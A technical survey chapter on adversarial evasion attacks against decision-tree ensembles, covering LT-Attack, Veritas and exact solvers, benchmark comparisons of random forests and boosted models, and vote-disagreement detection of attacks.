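1. Walk down each tree from the root, following every branch that an input could take if it differed from the current one in at most one feature.
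2. Abandon a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing a second feature.
3. At each leaf reached, record which feature has to change, the interval it has to move into, and how much the tree's output changes.
4. Collect the records of all the trees, add up the changes for each feature and interval, and choose the best total.

This method visits each node at most once, so the example takes a few hundred thousand operations, mostly to sort the records. The saving is roughly proportional to the number of trees, although the paper calls it "an exponential improvement". The saving was large enough for Kantchelian and colleagues to generate more than 11 million altered images for training.

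Symbolic prediction correctly handles trees that respond to one feature in opposite ways, because step 4 adds up their responses over each interval. When the three example trees contribute scores, the sum changes by −1.9 if the feature moves to 10 or below, −0.5 if it moves to between 12 and 17, and −0.9 if it moves above 17, so the attack chooses 10 or below. When the trees vote, the corresponding changes are −2, −2 and −4, so the attack moves the feature above 17. The longer distance doesn't matter under L0, which counts either move as one changed feature.

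The attack can fail when conflicts involve several features. Suppose an evasion requires changing three yes-or-no features, and the score is −1 with none of them changed, −2 with one, −3 with two and +1 with all three. After the first change, the best single move is to undo it. The algorithm has no rule against going back, so it would alternate between the original input and the changed one forever. The attack does solve the four-clause ensemble from the hardness proof, where no single change improves the score, because it makes the best available change even if that change gains nothing.

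### Swapping one leaf at a time

LT-Attack (leaf-tuple attack) starts from an input that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves it towards the original input. Zhang and colleagues designed it in 2020 to handle L1, L2 and L∞ distances on ensembles too large for the exact solver.

1. Add random noise to the original input until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halve the distance back to the original to get close to the boundary.
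2. List the leaf that this input reaches in each tree. Within the region where all these leaf boxes overlap, move to the point nearest the original.
3. Find the trees whose boxes have an edge at this point. Their thresholds are what prevents the point from moving closer.
4. For each of these trees, set its current leaf aside and work out the region that the other trees' boxes share. List the tree's other leaves whose boxes overlap that region.
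5. Among the swaps that keep the prediction wrong, choose the one whose new region comes nearest to the original. Repeat from step 2 until no swap brings the point closer.

The attack runs from 20 random starting points and returns the best result.

Step 4 prevents incompatible attacks because the overlap check rejects any leaf that requires a feature value ruled out by the other trees' current leaves. Step 3 keeps the search small. Zhang and colleagues prove that a swap in any other tree can't bring the point closer, because those trees aren't limiting how close it can get. On a digit model with 400 relevant trees, an average of 125 had an edge at the current point, giving about 370 candidate swaps in total. Checking these takes about as long as running one input through the model, whereas a label-only attack often needs hundreds of queries for a single step. The attack stopped after about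 159 rounds.

A leaf swap can jump between regions that an attack can't move between by following the boundary. Zhang and colleagues show this with three small trees over two features that range from 0 to 25. The first misclassified point is the corner of a box where the features are at most 3 and 2. Raising either feature slightly restores the correct prediction, so a boundary-following attack stops there. Later, reaching a better boundary point would require passing through (5, 10), which is further from the original input than the current point, so an attack that accepts only shorter distances never gets there. LT-Attack gets past both obstacles by changing one leaf at a time.

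The same effect appears with just two trees.

| Tree | Leaf box | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 1 at most 3, feature 2 at most 2 | −1 |
| 1 | Feature 1 at most 3, feature 2 above 2 | +1 |
| 1 | Feature 1 above 3, feature 2 at most 6 | +1 |
| 1 | Feature 1 above 3, feature 2 above 6 | −1 |
| 2 | Feature 1 at most 8 | 0 |
| 2 | Feature 1 above 8 | +3 |

The original input is (10, 10), with a score of +2. Suppose the attack has reached (3, 2), where the score is −1 and the L1 distance from the original is 15. A small increase in either feature makes the score +1. But if tree 2 keeps its leaf and tree 1 moves to its fourth leaf, the two leaves' boxes overlap where feature 1 is between 3 and 8 and feature 2 is above 6. The point in this region nearest the original is (8, 10), where the score is still −1. This single swap changes both features at once and gives the minimal perturbation,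 at a distance of 2.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much swapping leaves helps on a boosted model for handwritten digits. A version that moved one feature at a time found changes with an average L2 size of 0.229. Swapping leaves reduced the average to 0.108. A more thorough search, which tried every leaf of every tree and let the other trees change leaves as needed, reached 0.081 but took about 23 times as long.

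LT-Attack can still get stuck when several trees must change leaves at once. The simplest cause is a threshold that two trees share, since crossing it affects both. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow one step to change all the trees that use the same threshold. When the search stalls, they also try up to 300 random adjustments and continue if one gives a closer evasion.

They also prove that the attack never stops just because it failed to combine several good swaps. Suppose each of several swaps is possible on its own and brings the point closer, and making all of them together gives a misclassified input. Then at least one of them keeps the prediction wrong by itself, and the attack would have made that swap. Any better solution that the attack misses must therefore use a leaf that conflicts with another tree's current leaf, or one that brings the point no closer by itself.

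On a boosted model of 300 trees for HIGGS, the particle-physics dataset, LT-Attack stopped at a leaf combination that differed from the exact optimum in a median of 23 trees. By a greedy estimate, changing up to 8 trees at a time would have been enough to reach the optimum on about half the inputs. On the 1,000-tree model for the digits 2 and 6, the median difference was 172 trees, and changing up to 36 at a time would have been enough on about half the inputs. This comparison left out the random adjustments, so the full attack gets somewhat closer to the optimum.

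### How close the attacks come to the optimum

Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with the exact solver and several black-box attacks on boosted models for nine datasets. They took the models from earlier work by Chen and colleagues and scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. Most averages cover 500 test inputs, but the exact solver was so slow on the largest models that they ran it on only 50.

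One of the black-box attacks, Cube, comes from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. The attack picks a few features at random, moves each to one end of its L∞ budget, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The table shows the average L∞ size of the changes found on six of the datasets. No evasion can be smaller than the lower bound, which comes from Chen and colleagues' method of solving small groups of trees.

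| Dataset | Lower bound | Exact | LT-Attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.155 |
| Digits 2 or 6 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 0.480 |
| Forest cover | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
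| Web spam | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| HIGGS | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

On the handwritten digits, the true average is about 4 of the 255 grey levels. LT-Attack needed about 7, and SignOPT about 50. Relying on SignOPT would therefore overstate the model's robustness by a factor of almost 14, and relying on LT-Attack would overstate it by a factor of two. However, LT-Attack's result and the lower bound together bracket the true value without an exact search.

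The differences in running time are much larger than those in accuracy.

| Dataset | Exact solver, per input | LT-Attack, per input |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 375 s | 0.24 s |
| Clothing images | 15 min | 0.37 s |
| Digits 2 or 6 | 29 s | 0.22 s |
| Forest cover | 10 min | 0.04 s |
| Web spam | 28 s | 0.05 s |
| HIGGS | 52 min | 0.04 s |

On HIGGS, LT-Attack found changes of almost exactly the optimal size in less than a ten-thousandth of the time needed to find the optimal change. All the attacks ran with 20 processor threads, so they would take longer on an ordinary laptop.

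LT-Attack came closer to the optimum under L2 than under L∞. Its changes on the digits were 1.67 times as large as necessary under L2 and 2.07 times under L∞, probably because only the largest change counts under L∞. If 50 pixels have all moved by the maximum amount, moving one of them back reduces the L2 distance but not the L∞ distance. Zhang and colleagues use the L2 distance to break such ties.

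An ensemble that takes an exact solver longer to attack isn't necessarily harder for LT-Attack. On a robustly trained digit model, the exact solver's time rose to 20 minutes per input, but LT-Attack's changes were only 7% larger than the smallest possible.

On random forests, LT-Attack did better still. Under L2 it matched the optimum to within rounding on six of the nine datasets and was at most 7% above it on the others. Under L∞ it matched the optimum on three and was at most 17% above it on the rest. Exact attacks were also faster on the forests. For HIGGS, the solver took 21 seconds per input on the forest and 52 minutes on the boosted model, although both had 300 trees up to 8 levels deep. Boosted trees correct one another's errors, so their outputs may conflict more often, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

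### Building a leaf combination tree by tree

LT-Attack always works with a complete leaf combination, whereas Veritas starts with an empty one and fills it in. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas as a general tool for checking the properties of tree ensembles. To look for an evasion within a budget, Veritas keeps only the leaves that the attacker can reach and chooses one from each tree in turn.

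A partial choice $s$ contains leaves from the first $m$ trees, and their boxes must overlap. Veritas ranks partial choices by an optimistic estimate of the final score. If $v_k(\ell)$ is the value of leaf $\ell$ in tree $k$, with positive values favouring the wrong class, the estimate is

$$U(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_k(\ell_k)+\sum_{k=m+1}^{K}\ \max_{\ell\ \text{compatible with}\ s} v_k(\ell).$$

The first sum covers the leaves already chosen. The second adds the best value each remaining tree could contribute, considering only leaves that overlap the region chosen so far. These leaves may conflict with one another, so the estimate can be too high but never too low. Veritas repeatedly extends the partial choice with the highest estimate. When a complete leaf combination has the highest estimate, no other combination can score higher, so the search has found the exact optimum.

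Before the search chooses any leaf, the estimate equals the bound that treats every tree separately. As the search chooses leaves, the estimate starts to account for conflicts between them. In the example of three voting trees with a budget of 2, trees 1 and 2 could each vote for the wrong class and tree 3 could not, so the estimate starts at 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and an attack looks possible. If tree 1 takes its wrong-class leaf, the value is at most 10. Tree 2's wrong-class leaf needs a value above 12, so it is ruled out, and the estimate falls to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If tree 1 takes its other leaf, the estimate is −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. Both estimates are negative, so the search has proved in one step that no attack exists.

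An attacker or a defender can also stop the search early. No evasion can score higher than the highest estimate on the list, so a negative value proves that the input is safe. Veritas can also give less weight to the second sum, so that the search favours nearly complete leaf combinations and finds a complete one sooner. The first one found may not be optimal, but it corresponds to a real input, and the attack succeeds if that input gets the wrong label.

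Devos and colleagues used Veritas to run 1,260 searches on a boosted digit model with 50 trees of depth 5, each for the smallest L∞ change that would turn one digit into another chosen digit. In 99% of them, Veritas proved that its answer was optimal to the nearest grey level. It also reached the best bound that the older method of Chen and colleagues could provide faster than that method did in 98% of cases, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. Small budgets make the search easier because the attacker can reach only a few leaves in each tree. Finding the highest score that an ensemble can give to any possible input was much harder, and on larger models Veritas often ended with a range instead of an exact answer.

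These experiments didn't include LT-Attack. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Veritas on 10,000 inputs for each of four boosted models. On the digits, LT-Attack took 48 minutes and Veritas took 0.8. Across the four models, Veritas was between 25 and 60 times faster, with the same success rate. But LT-Attack tries to make the change as small as possible, whereas Veritas, as used here, searches for the most confident misclassification within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Veritas therefore suits an attacker who only has to stay within the limit, but a researcher who wants to know how large a change is necessary would have to run it repeatedly with different limits.

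### Attacking the same model thousands of times

The attacks described so far start from scratch on each input, but attackers and evaluators often target the same model many times. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of scammers who need to register many web domains with a registry that uses a classifier to flag suspicious ones.

They found that evasions of the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. They used the exact solver to generate 10,000 evasions on a digit dataset with 784 features and on a web-spam dataset with 254. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the evasions. They suspect that some parts of an ensemble are unusually sensitive, so crossing a few thresholds there changes the prediction a lot. This fits the earlier finding that the trees of ordinary forests reuse a few important features.

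Their method learns these features from the first few hundred attacks and restricts later searches to them.

1. Attack a first batch of 100 inputs without restrictions and count how often each feature changes.
2. Select the 5% of features that change most often. For each further input, fix all the others at their original values and remove every branch that this makes unreachable.
3. Attack the smaller trees that remain.
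4. After each further batch of 100, check statistically whether the restricted search misses too many evasions. If it might miss more than 25%, enlarge the selection to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40% of the features.

Any evasion of the smaller trees also works on the full ensemble, because the altered input would never take the removed branches. A failed search doesn't rule out an evasion, since one may require changing a fixed feature. A second version of the method therefore runs the full search whenever the restricted one fails or takes too long.

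Cascioli and colleagues tested both versions on ten datasets with the exact solver and Veritas. The table shows how long the full search took to attack 10,000 inputs on three of the datasets, and how many times faster the two versions were.

| Dataset | Ensemble | Exact solver | Restricted | With fallback | Veritas | Restricted | With fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | XGBoost | 23.9 min | 6.9× | 5.1× | 48 s | 2.5× | 2.1× |
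| Digits | Forest | 36.6 min | 5.7× | 4.8× | 3.3 min | 3.2× | 2.9× |
| Particle physics | XGBoost | 3.3 h | 4.1× | 1.8× | 20 s | 2.9× | 2.4× |
| Particle physics | Forest | 5.1 h | 3.0× | 1.4× | 41.8 min | 21.4× | 2.5× |
| Vehicle | XGBoost | 2.5 h | 5.9× | 3.4× | 19.4 min | 15.6× | 1.9× |
| Vehicle | Forest | 3.8 h | 7.1× | 5.8× | 42.8 min | 9.1× | 1.1× |

Across all the experiments, including those on robustly trained forests, the restricted search was on average 9 times faster, and the version that can fall back on the full search was 4 times faster. The restricted search used an average of 17% of the features and found an evasion in about 90% of the cases where one existed. The fallback finds the remaining evasions but can eliminate most of the speedup. On the vehicle forest, Veritas fell back on the full search for a third of the inputs and was only 1.1 times faster. The method also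 gave no consistent benefit on datasets with fewer than 25 features.

The exact solver took 0.14 seconds per input on the boosted digit model here, compared with 375 seconds in the 2020 benchmark. The model here had 50 trees of depth 6 and distinguished two groups of digits, while the benchmark model had 200 trees of depth 8 for each of ten digits. The computers also differed, but that can't explain a more than 2,000-fold difference in time. Whether an exact attack is practical therefore depends heavily on the size of the ensemble.

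Depth probably also explains why forests were harder to attack than boosted models in these experiments, when the 2020 benchmark had found the opposite. The exact solver took longer on the forest for eight of the ten datasets, even though Cascioli and colleagues had limited the forests to 25 trees for this attack, half as many as the boosted models had. The forest trees could be 10 levels deep, compared with 4 to 6 for the boosted trees. In 2020, both kinds of ensemble had trees of similar depth.

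Restricting the search to selected features removes many conflicts, but it can also exclude features that would let the attacker avoid a conflict. In the earlier variant of the three voting trees, raising a second feature avoided the conflict over the shared one and reduced the minimal L∞ perturbation from 6 to 3. If the search excludes the second feature, it finds only the evasion of size 6, and with a budget of 4 it finds none.

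The version with fallback would find the missing evasion at a budget of 4, so it gives the correct adversarial accuracy as long as the full search finishes. At a budget of 7, the restricted search succeeds with the change of size 6, so the full search never runs. Cascioli and colleagues therefore warn that both versions can overstate the minimal perturbation. Their budgets were fairly generous, at 0.3 for the digits, leaving room for evasions much larger than the smallest one. With tighter budgets, the restricted search would probably miss more evasions.

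## Whether ensembles are harder to fool in practice

The usual argument that combining trees protects against evasion has three steps.

1. Changes that flip different trees often conflict, because they need different values of the same feature.
2. Flipping the ensemble's prediction therefore takes a larger change than flipping one tree's.
3. An attacker with a fixed budget therefore fails more often against an ensemble.

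A separate claim is that tree ensembles are harder to fool than other kinds of model. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) notes that people might believe trees are more robust than neural networks because their outputs change in steps instead of smoothly. An ensemble could be harder to fool than any of its trees and still easier to fool than a logistic regression, so evidence for one claim doesn't settle the other.

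### What a majority vote guarantees

For majority votes, part of the argument can be proved. By the earlier lower bound, a forest's minimal perturbation is at least the $k$-th smallest of its correct trees' distances, where $k$ is the number of trees that must flip. If all 101 trees classify an input correctly, the attacker must flip 51, so the bound is the median distance. The forest is then at least as hard to fool on that input as its median tree, even if none of the attacks on individual trees conflict. The guarantee weakens as the vote gets closer. At 60 votes to 41, the attacker must flip only 10 trees, so the bound is the tenth smallest of 60 distances.

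This bound compares a forest with its own deep, randomly restricted trees, which may be easier to fool than a tree trained for use on its own. Boosted ensembles have no such guarantee, because their trees output corrections to a running score rather than classifications.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a much stronger result under a much stronger assumption. Suppose an attack fools each of $K$ models on a share of inputs no larger than $p$, with $p$ below one half, and suppose the models fail independently of one another. Then the share of inputs on which the attack fools a majority is at most

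$$\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^{K}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, the bound is 38% for 11 trees and 0.015% for 101. If the assumption held, adding trees would soon make a forest almost impossible to fool.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a version for models whose failures are correlated. If no two models' failures have a correlation above $\rho$ in size, the share is at most

$$\frac{V}{V+\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}, \qquad \text{where } V = p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

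With $p = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this upper limit is 36% for 101 trees and never falls below 34%, however many trees the forest has. A real forest may do better.

A low correlation between trees' failures is weak evidence that an ensemble is hard to fool, because the attacker chooses each change after looking at the trees. Suppose that on 90% of inputs the attacker fools 51 of 101 trees, a different random set each time, and that on the other 10% no tree is wrong. Each tree then fails on only 45% of inputs, and the correlation between two trees' failures is about 0.08. Independent trees with the same failure rate would lose the vote on about 18% of inputs. These trees lose it on 90%, because whenever the attacker fools any trees, he fools just enough for a majority.

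### The 2016 comparison

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues used their exact attack to compare two tree ensembles with five other models. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in 784-pixel images, with pixel brightness between 0 and 1. They trained the models on 11,876 images and chose each model's settings to minimise its error on the 1,990 test images. They then took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would flip each model's classification, measured by each of the four norms.

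| Model | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees, up to depth 22) | 0.20% | exact |
| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Maxout model | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | best effort |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | best effort |

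The maxout model has thirty linear classifiers for each digit and predicts the digit with the highest-scoring classifier. The support vector machine is a kernel machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to stored training images.

Both tree ensembles were the least robust models under all four norms, although they misclassified only four or five of the 1,990 test images. The support vector machine appeared the most robust, and the neural network and the maxout model were about equal. Kantchelian and colleagues showed the sizes of the changes only in a chart. On the same task, Zhang and colleagues later found an average minimal L1 perturbation of 0.568 for another boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, which is equivalent to brightening one black pixel to slightly above mid-grey.

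The two logistic regressions also differed, with the L1-penalized one clearly easier to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to the penalty concentrating the weight on a few pixels, so that a small change to one of them changes the score a lot. Tree ensembles that rely heavily on a few pixels may be fragile for a similar reason.

The attacks were not equally strong. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use projected gradient descent, or a search over one pixel at a time for L0. These methods can miss smaller changes that would fool the model, so the chart may overstate their robustness. But the attacks on the logistic regressions and the maxout model were exact, like those on the trees, and these models were still harder to fool than the trees.

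The choice of task limits the 2016 ranking more seriously. Telling a 2 from a 6 is easy, most of the pixels are fully black or fully white, and ordinary boosted models place many thresholds close to those two values. Ten years later, in Zaro's results on network traffic, the random forest was more robust than the neural network at the same budget. So the 2016 ranking shows that tree ensembles aren't inherently robust, but it doesn't show that they are always the weakest choice.

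The comparison also didn't include a decision tree on its own, so we can't tell from it whether the ensembles were fragile because of how they combine trees or in spite of it.

### Forests against boosted trees

Incompatible attacks should protect forests more than boosted ensembles, because no tree in a forest can outweigh several others. If this effect dominated, fooling a forest would take larger changes than fooling a boosted ensemble on every dataset. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured exact minimal perturbations for both kinds of ensemble on the same nine datasets, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the averages for six of the datasets.

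| Dataset | Boosted, L2 | Forest, L2 | Boosted, L∞ | Forest, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.280 | 0.402 | 0.222 | 0.332 |
| Diabetes | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.056 | 0.103 |
| Digits 2 or 6 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.032 |

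On the other three datasets (web spam, forest cover and HIGGS), the average L∞ change needed to fool the forest was between 1.5 and 2.5 times that needed to fool the boosted model. The forest was therefore harder to fool on seven of the nine datasets. But on the ten handwritten digits, an average L2 change of 0.018 was enough to fool the forest, less than half of what the boosted model needed. A change of that size is equivalent to shifting a single pixel by fewer than 5 of its 255 grey levels.

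The random forests and boosted ensembles had the same number of trees and the same maximum depth on seven of the datasets, including the digits, so size doesn't explain the reversal on the digits. On diabetes and ijcnn1 the forests had more trees, and on diabetes they were also deeper.

Accuracy may matter more, because a forest that makes many mistakes probably also decides many classifications by a narrow vote, which is easy to overturn. Zhang and colleagues limited their forests to between 4 and 8 levels, which is shallow for a forest, and some of them classified poorly. The forest for all ten digits classified 90.7% of test images correctly, and the one for the digits 2 and 6 classified 96.3% correctly, compared with 99.8% for the much deeper 2016 forest. Accuracy can't be the full explanation, though, because fooling the forest for 2s and 6s still took larger changes than fooling its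 boosted counterpart.

Averages like these also don't show which model holds up better at a given budget. Suppose one model has a minimal perturbation of 0.01 on half of its inputs and 0.11 on the rest, while another has 0.05 on all of them. The first has the higher average, 0.06 against 0.05, but an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can flip half of its predictions and none of the second model's.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* uses an exact solver to compare the two kinds of ensemble at fixed L∞ budgets. The last two columns of the table show adversarial accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack.

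| Dataset | Budget | Forest: ordinary, under attack | Boosted: ordinary, under attack | Forest: share kept | Boosted: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.97, 0.86 | 0.93, 0.84 | 89% | 90% |
| Malware prediction | 0.007 | 0.58, 0.41 | 0.56, 0.45 | 71% | 80% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 0.92, 0.83 | 0.85, 0.80 | 90% | 94% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.69, 0.66 | 96% | 96% |
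| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 0.77, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.03 | 13% | 4% |
| Adult income | 0.0033 | 0.85, 0.84 | 0.81, 0.81 | 99% | 100% |

The forests were more accurate than the boosted models under attack on five of the six datasets, but they were also more accurate without an attack on all six. The boosted models kept a larger share of their correct predictions under attack on four. Most of the forests' lead therefore came from their higher accuracy without an attack. The shares also need some caution because, according to the paper, a model can look robust by predicting the most common class nearly every time.

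Each budget was chosen so that a tuned forest would lose about a tenth of its correct predictions, but on the payment-fraud data, the forest in the table, which was tuned in a separate experiment, lost 87% of them. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which may mean that two forests trained on the same data can differ enormously in robustness depending on settings such as depth.

Neither random forests nor gradient-boosted ensembles are reliably harder to fool, and neither had an advantage against the black-box attacks of July 2026. Giving each tree an equal vote may help random forests, but other properties of the trees and the data can outweigh that benefit.

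### One tree against many

The argument for ensembles concerns the effect of adding more trees to a single tree. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) comes closest to testing this directly, since it reports attacks on single decision trees and random forests for the same nine datasets. However, it uses an exact attack on the single trees and only an approximate one on the forests, where the exact attack took too much computation.

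The approximate attack considers only regions of the feature space that contain training examples, so it can miss much smaller changes elsewhere that would also fool the model. Zhang and colleagues later found that, on boosted ensembles, its average L∞ change was 1.1 times the true minimum for the breast-cancer data, twice the minimum for the diabetes data, and 70 times the minimum for the handwritten digits. A forest may therefore appear more robust than a tree only because the forest was tested with the approximate attack and the tree with the exact one. But if even the approximate attack finds smaller changes on the forest than the exact attack finds on the tree, the forest is certainly easier to fool.

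*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* avoids this problem by using the exact solver throughout, although its smallest forests have five trees. The experiment covers forests of 5, 11, 25, 56 and 125 trees, with maximum depths of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. For each combination, it finds the L∞ budget at which an attacker can flip about a tenth of the forest's correct predictions, so a larger budget means a more robust forest.

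The number of trees had "low to no effect" on this budget once a forest had enough of them. Depth had a clearer effect on the income, credit and fraud datasets, where the budget tended to shrink as the trees got deeper, so the deeper forests were easier to fool. On the small ionosphere dataset there was no clear pattern.

The solver's running time grew exponentially, or as some high power, with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth of the trees made the calculation between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. Over this range, extra trees made an exact attack take far longer without reliably making the forest harder to fool.

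In theory, once a random forest has enough trees, adding more hardly moves the boundary between classes. With the training data fixed, the trees are independent draws from the same random procedure, so their average output at any given input settles towards a fixed value as their number grows. Each new tree adds thresholds but also reduces the weight of every other tree in the average. Extra depth adds thresholds without reducing any tree's weight. A tree of depth 3 has at most 7 tests and a tree of depth 9 has up to 511, but their votes count equally. The deeper tree is likely to have more thresholds close to any given input.

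(This reasoning doesn't apply to boosting, where each tree depends on the ones before it and new trees don't dilute the old ones.)

The experiment could hide some benefit of adding trees because the budget it reports depends on the most fragile tenth of the inputs. Votes on those inputs are probably close, so an attacker has to flip only a few trees, and the theorem about majority votes guarantees very little. Inputs with large margins might still gain from extra trees. The paper leaves the comparison between an ensemble and one of its trees to future research.

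Deeper trees can make an ensemble harder to fool when it is trained to resist attacks. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* tested boosted trees trained this way at several depths. Trees of depth 4 had a lower error under attack than trees of depth 2 on every dataset. Depth 8 lowered the error further on only some datasets, but on the ten digits and the clothing images the error kept falling up to depth 30. Ordinary training uses the additional tests in deeper trees to separate the training examples more finely, whereas robust training can use them to keep thresholds away from the data, so the position of the thresholds probably matters more than their number.

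### Attacks aimed at several trees at once

Hsu and colleagues tested whether one change can fool many trees at once. They used Rashomon sets, which contain all the models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. A Rashomon set of small decision trees can contain more than a million trees.

For each of six datasets, they built such a set from 100 examples and picked up to ten trees from it. They started with the best tree and repeatedly added the one whose predictions differed most from those of the trees already picked. After each addition, they searched all combinations of the trees' regions for altered inputs that would fool every tree picked so far. The search takes exponential time, so they stopped at ten.

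As the attack targeted more trees, accuracy on the altered inputs rose for the best-performing tree, for the worst-performing tree, and on average. An attack aimed only at the best tree hurt that tree more and the group as a whole less. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, that changes which fool different trees are hard to combine.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that a voting ensemble would be robust. Hsu and colleagues themselves describe attacking several trees at once as fundamentally different from attacking an ensemble. Against nine voting trees, an attacker needs to fool only five, and can pick the five that are easiest to fool on a given input. The experiment measured the accuracy of each tree, not of their vote. It also used trees selected to be as different as possible, while a random forest uses whatever trees its training produces.

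The individual trees are also a weak baseline. On three datasets, Hsu and colleagues attacked each small tree separately and let the attacker flip one yes-or-no feature per input. Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for every tree except one. An ensemble could be far more robust than trees like these and still fail on many inputs.

In another experiment, they attacked only the best tree in each set, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, and tested all the other trees on the altered inputs. The sets contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees. The more a tree's predictions on ordinary inputs differed from the best tree's, the more accurate it tended to be on the altered ones. The rank correlation between this difference and accuracy under attack was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets and positive on the other two.

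A simple inequality lies behind this. If $L'(f)$ is the error of tree $f$ on the altered inputs and $H'(f,g)$ is the share of those inputs on which trees $f$ and $g$ disagree, then

$$|L'(f)-L'(g)| \le H'(f,g).$$

Suppose the attacked tree is right on 20% of the altered inputs and a second tree disagrees with it on 10% of them. The second tree can then be right on at most 30%. So a tree can help outvote a fooled tree only on the altered inputs where the two disagree.

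### Why trained trees often fail together

Conflicts between trees protect some inputs, but in the ordinary boosted models from 2019 discussed earlier, they never protected more than about a tenth of the test set. The way training algorithms build trees may explain why the effect is often so small.

The trees in an ensemble learn from largely the same data. In a random forest, each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the training examples, and any two trees share about 40% of the examples. Accurate trees also can't disagree very often on ordinary inputs. If two trees each misclassify 5% of these inputs, they disagree on at most 10%. They can disagree more often on altered inputs, but nothing in ordinary training encourages this.

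Trees trained on shared data also tend to learn the same relationship between a feature and the class. If messages with many links are mostly spam, nearly every tree that tests the number of links will tend to predict spam above its threshold. Suppose three trees have thresholds at 4, 5 and 6, and a spam message has 7 links. Removing one link flips the tree with its threshold at 6 to "legitimate", removing two also flips the one at 5, and removing three flips them all. The spammer needs a somewhat larger change than for one tree, but a change that helps fool one tree never pushes another towards "spam". That conflict requires trees that respond to the feature in opposite ways, which can happen if, say, both very short and very long messages are suspicious, or if some trees have fitted chance patterns.

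Many trees reuse the same few strong features, which makes an ensemble easier to evade. Crossing a threshold that several trees share changes all their outputs at once, which may be why successful evasions repeatedly change the same few features.

Thresholds also tend to lie close to the data. Ordinary training scores a split by how well it separates the training examples, regardless of how far they are from the threshold. In their work on robust trees, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten points and two features. A greedy training algorithm prefers a split on one feature that classifies 80% of the points correctly, but every point lies so near the threshold that an attacker can push it across, which reduces the accuracy to zero. A split on the other feature classifies only 70% correctly but keeps that accuracy under the same attack.

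Random forests sometimes avoid such a choice, because a tree that can't consider the fragile feature has to use the other one. But in a forest of 101 stumps that each use one of the two splits, the vote always matches the prediction of the more common split. If 51 stumps use the fragile split, the forest is right on 80% of the points normally and on none under attack, even though the other 50 stumps are still right on 70%. Switching one stump to the robust split would make the forest right on 70% of the points, with or without an attack.

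## Disagreement among trees as a sign of attack

In the forest of 101 stumps just described, the attack often succeeds by only 51 votes to 50. A defender who looked at the vote count as well as the label might suspect an attack.

An attacker who wants the smallest possible change tends to leave the trees in disagreement, because the search stops as soon as the sum of their outputs crosses zero. The change also moves the input to new leaves in some trees but not others, which may produce a combination of leaves that ordinary inputs rarely reach. A defender can check for either sign without retraining the ensemble, and can withhold the prediction if one appears.

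### Counting a split vote as a warning

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, gave a malware-detecting forest a third possible answer, "uncertain". They call the method mutual-agreement analysis.

1. Let every tree vote, and compute the share $v$ of trees that vote "malicious".
2. Compute the agreement $A = 2\,|v-\tfrac12|$, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
3. If $A$ is below a threshold, usually 50%, answer "uncertain". Otherwise give the majority's answer.

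With a threshold of 50%, the forest is uncertain whenever between 25% and 75% of the trees vote "malicious".

Suppose 99 of 101 trees classify a malicious file correctly. An attacker who flips 49 of them brings the vote to 50 "malicious" against 51 "benign". A plain majority would call the file benign, but the agreement is only 0.01, so the answer is "uncertain". To get a clear "benign", the attacker must leave at most 25 "malicious" votes, which means flipping 74 trees. By the earlier bound for voting, the change must then be at least as large as the 74th smallest of the correct trees' distances, instead of the 49th.

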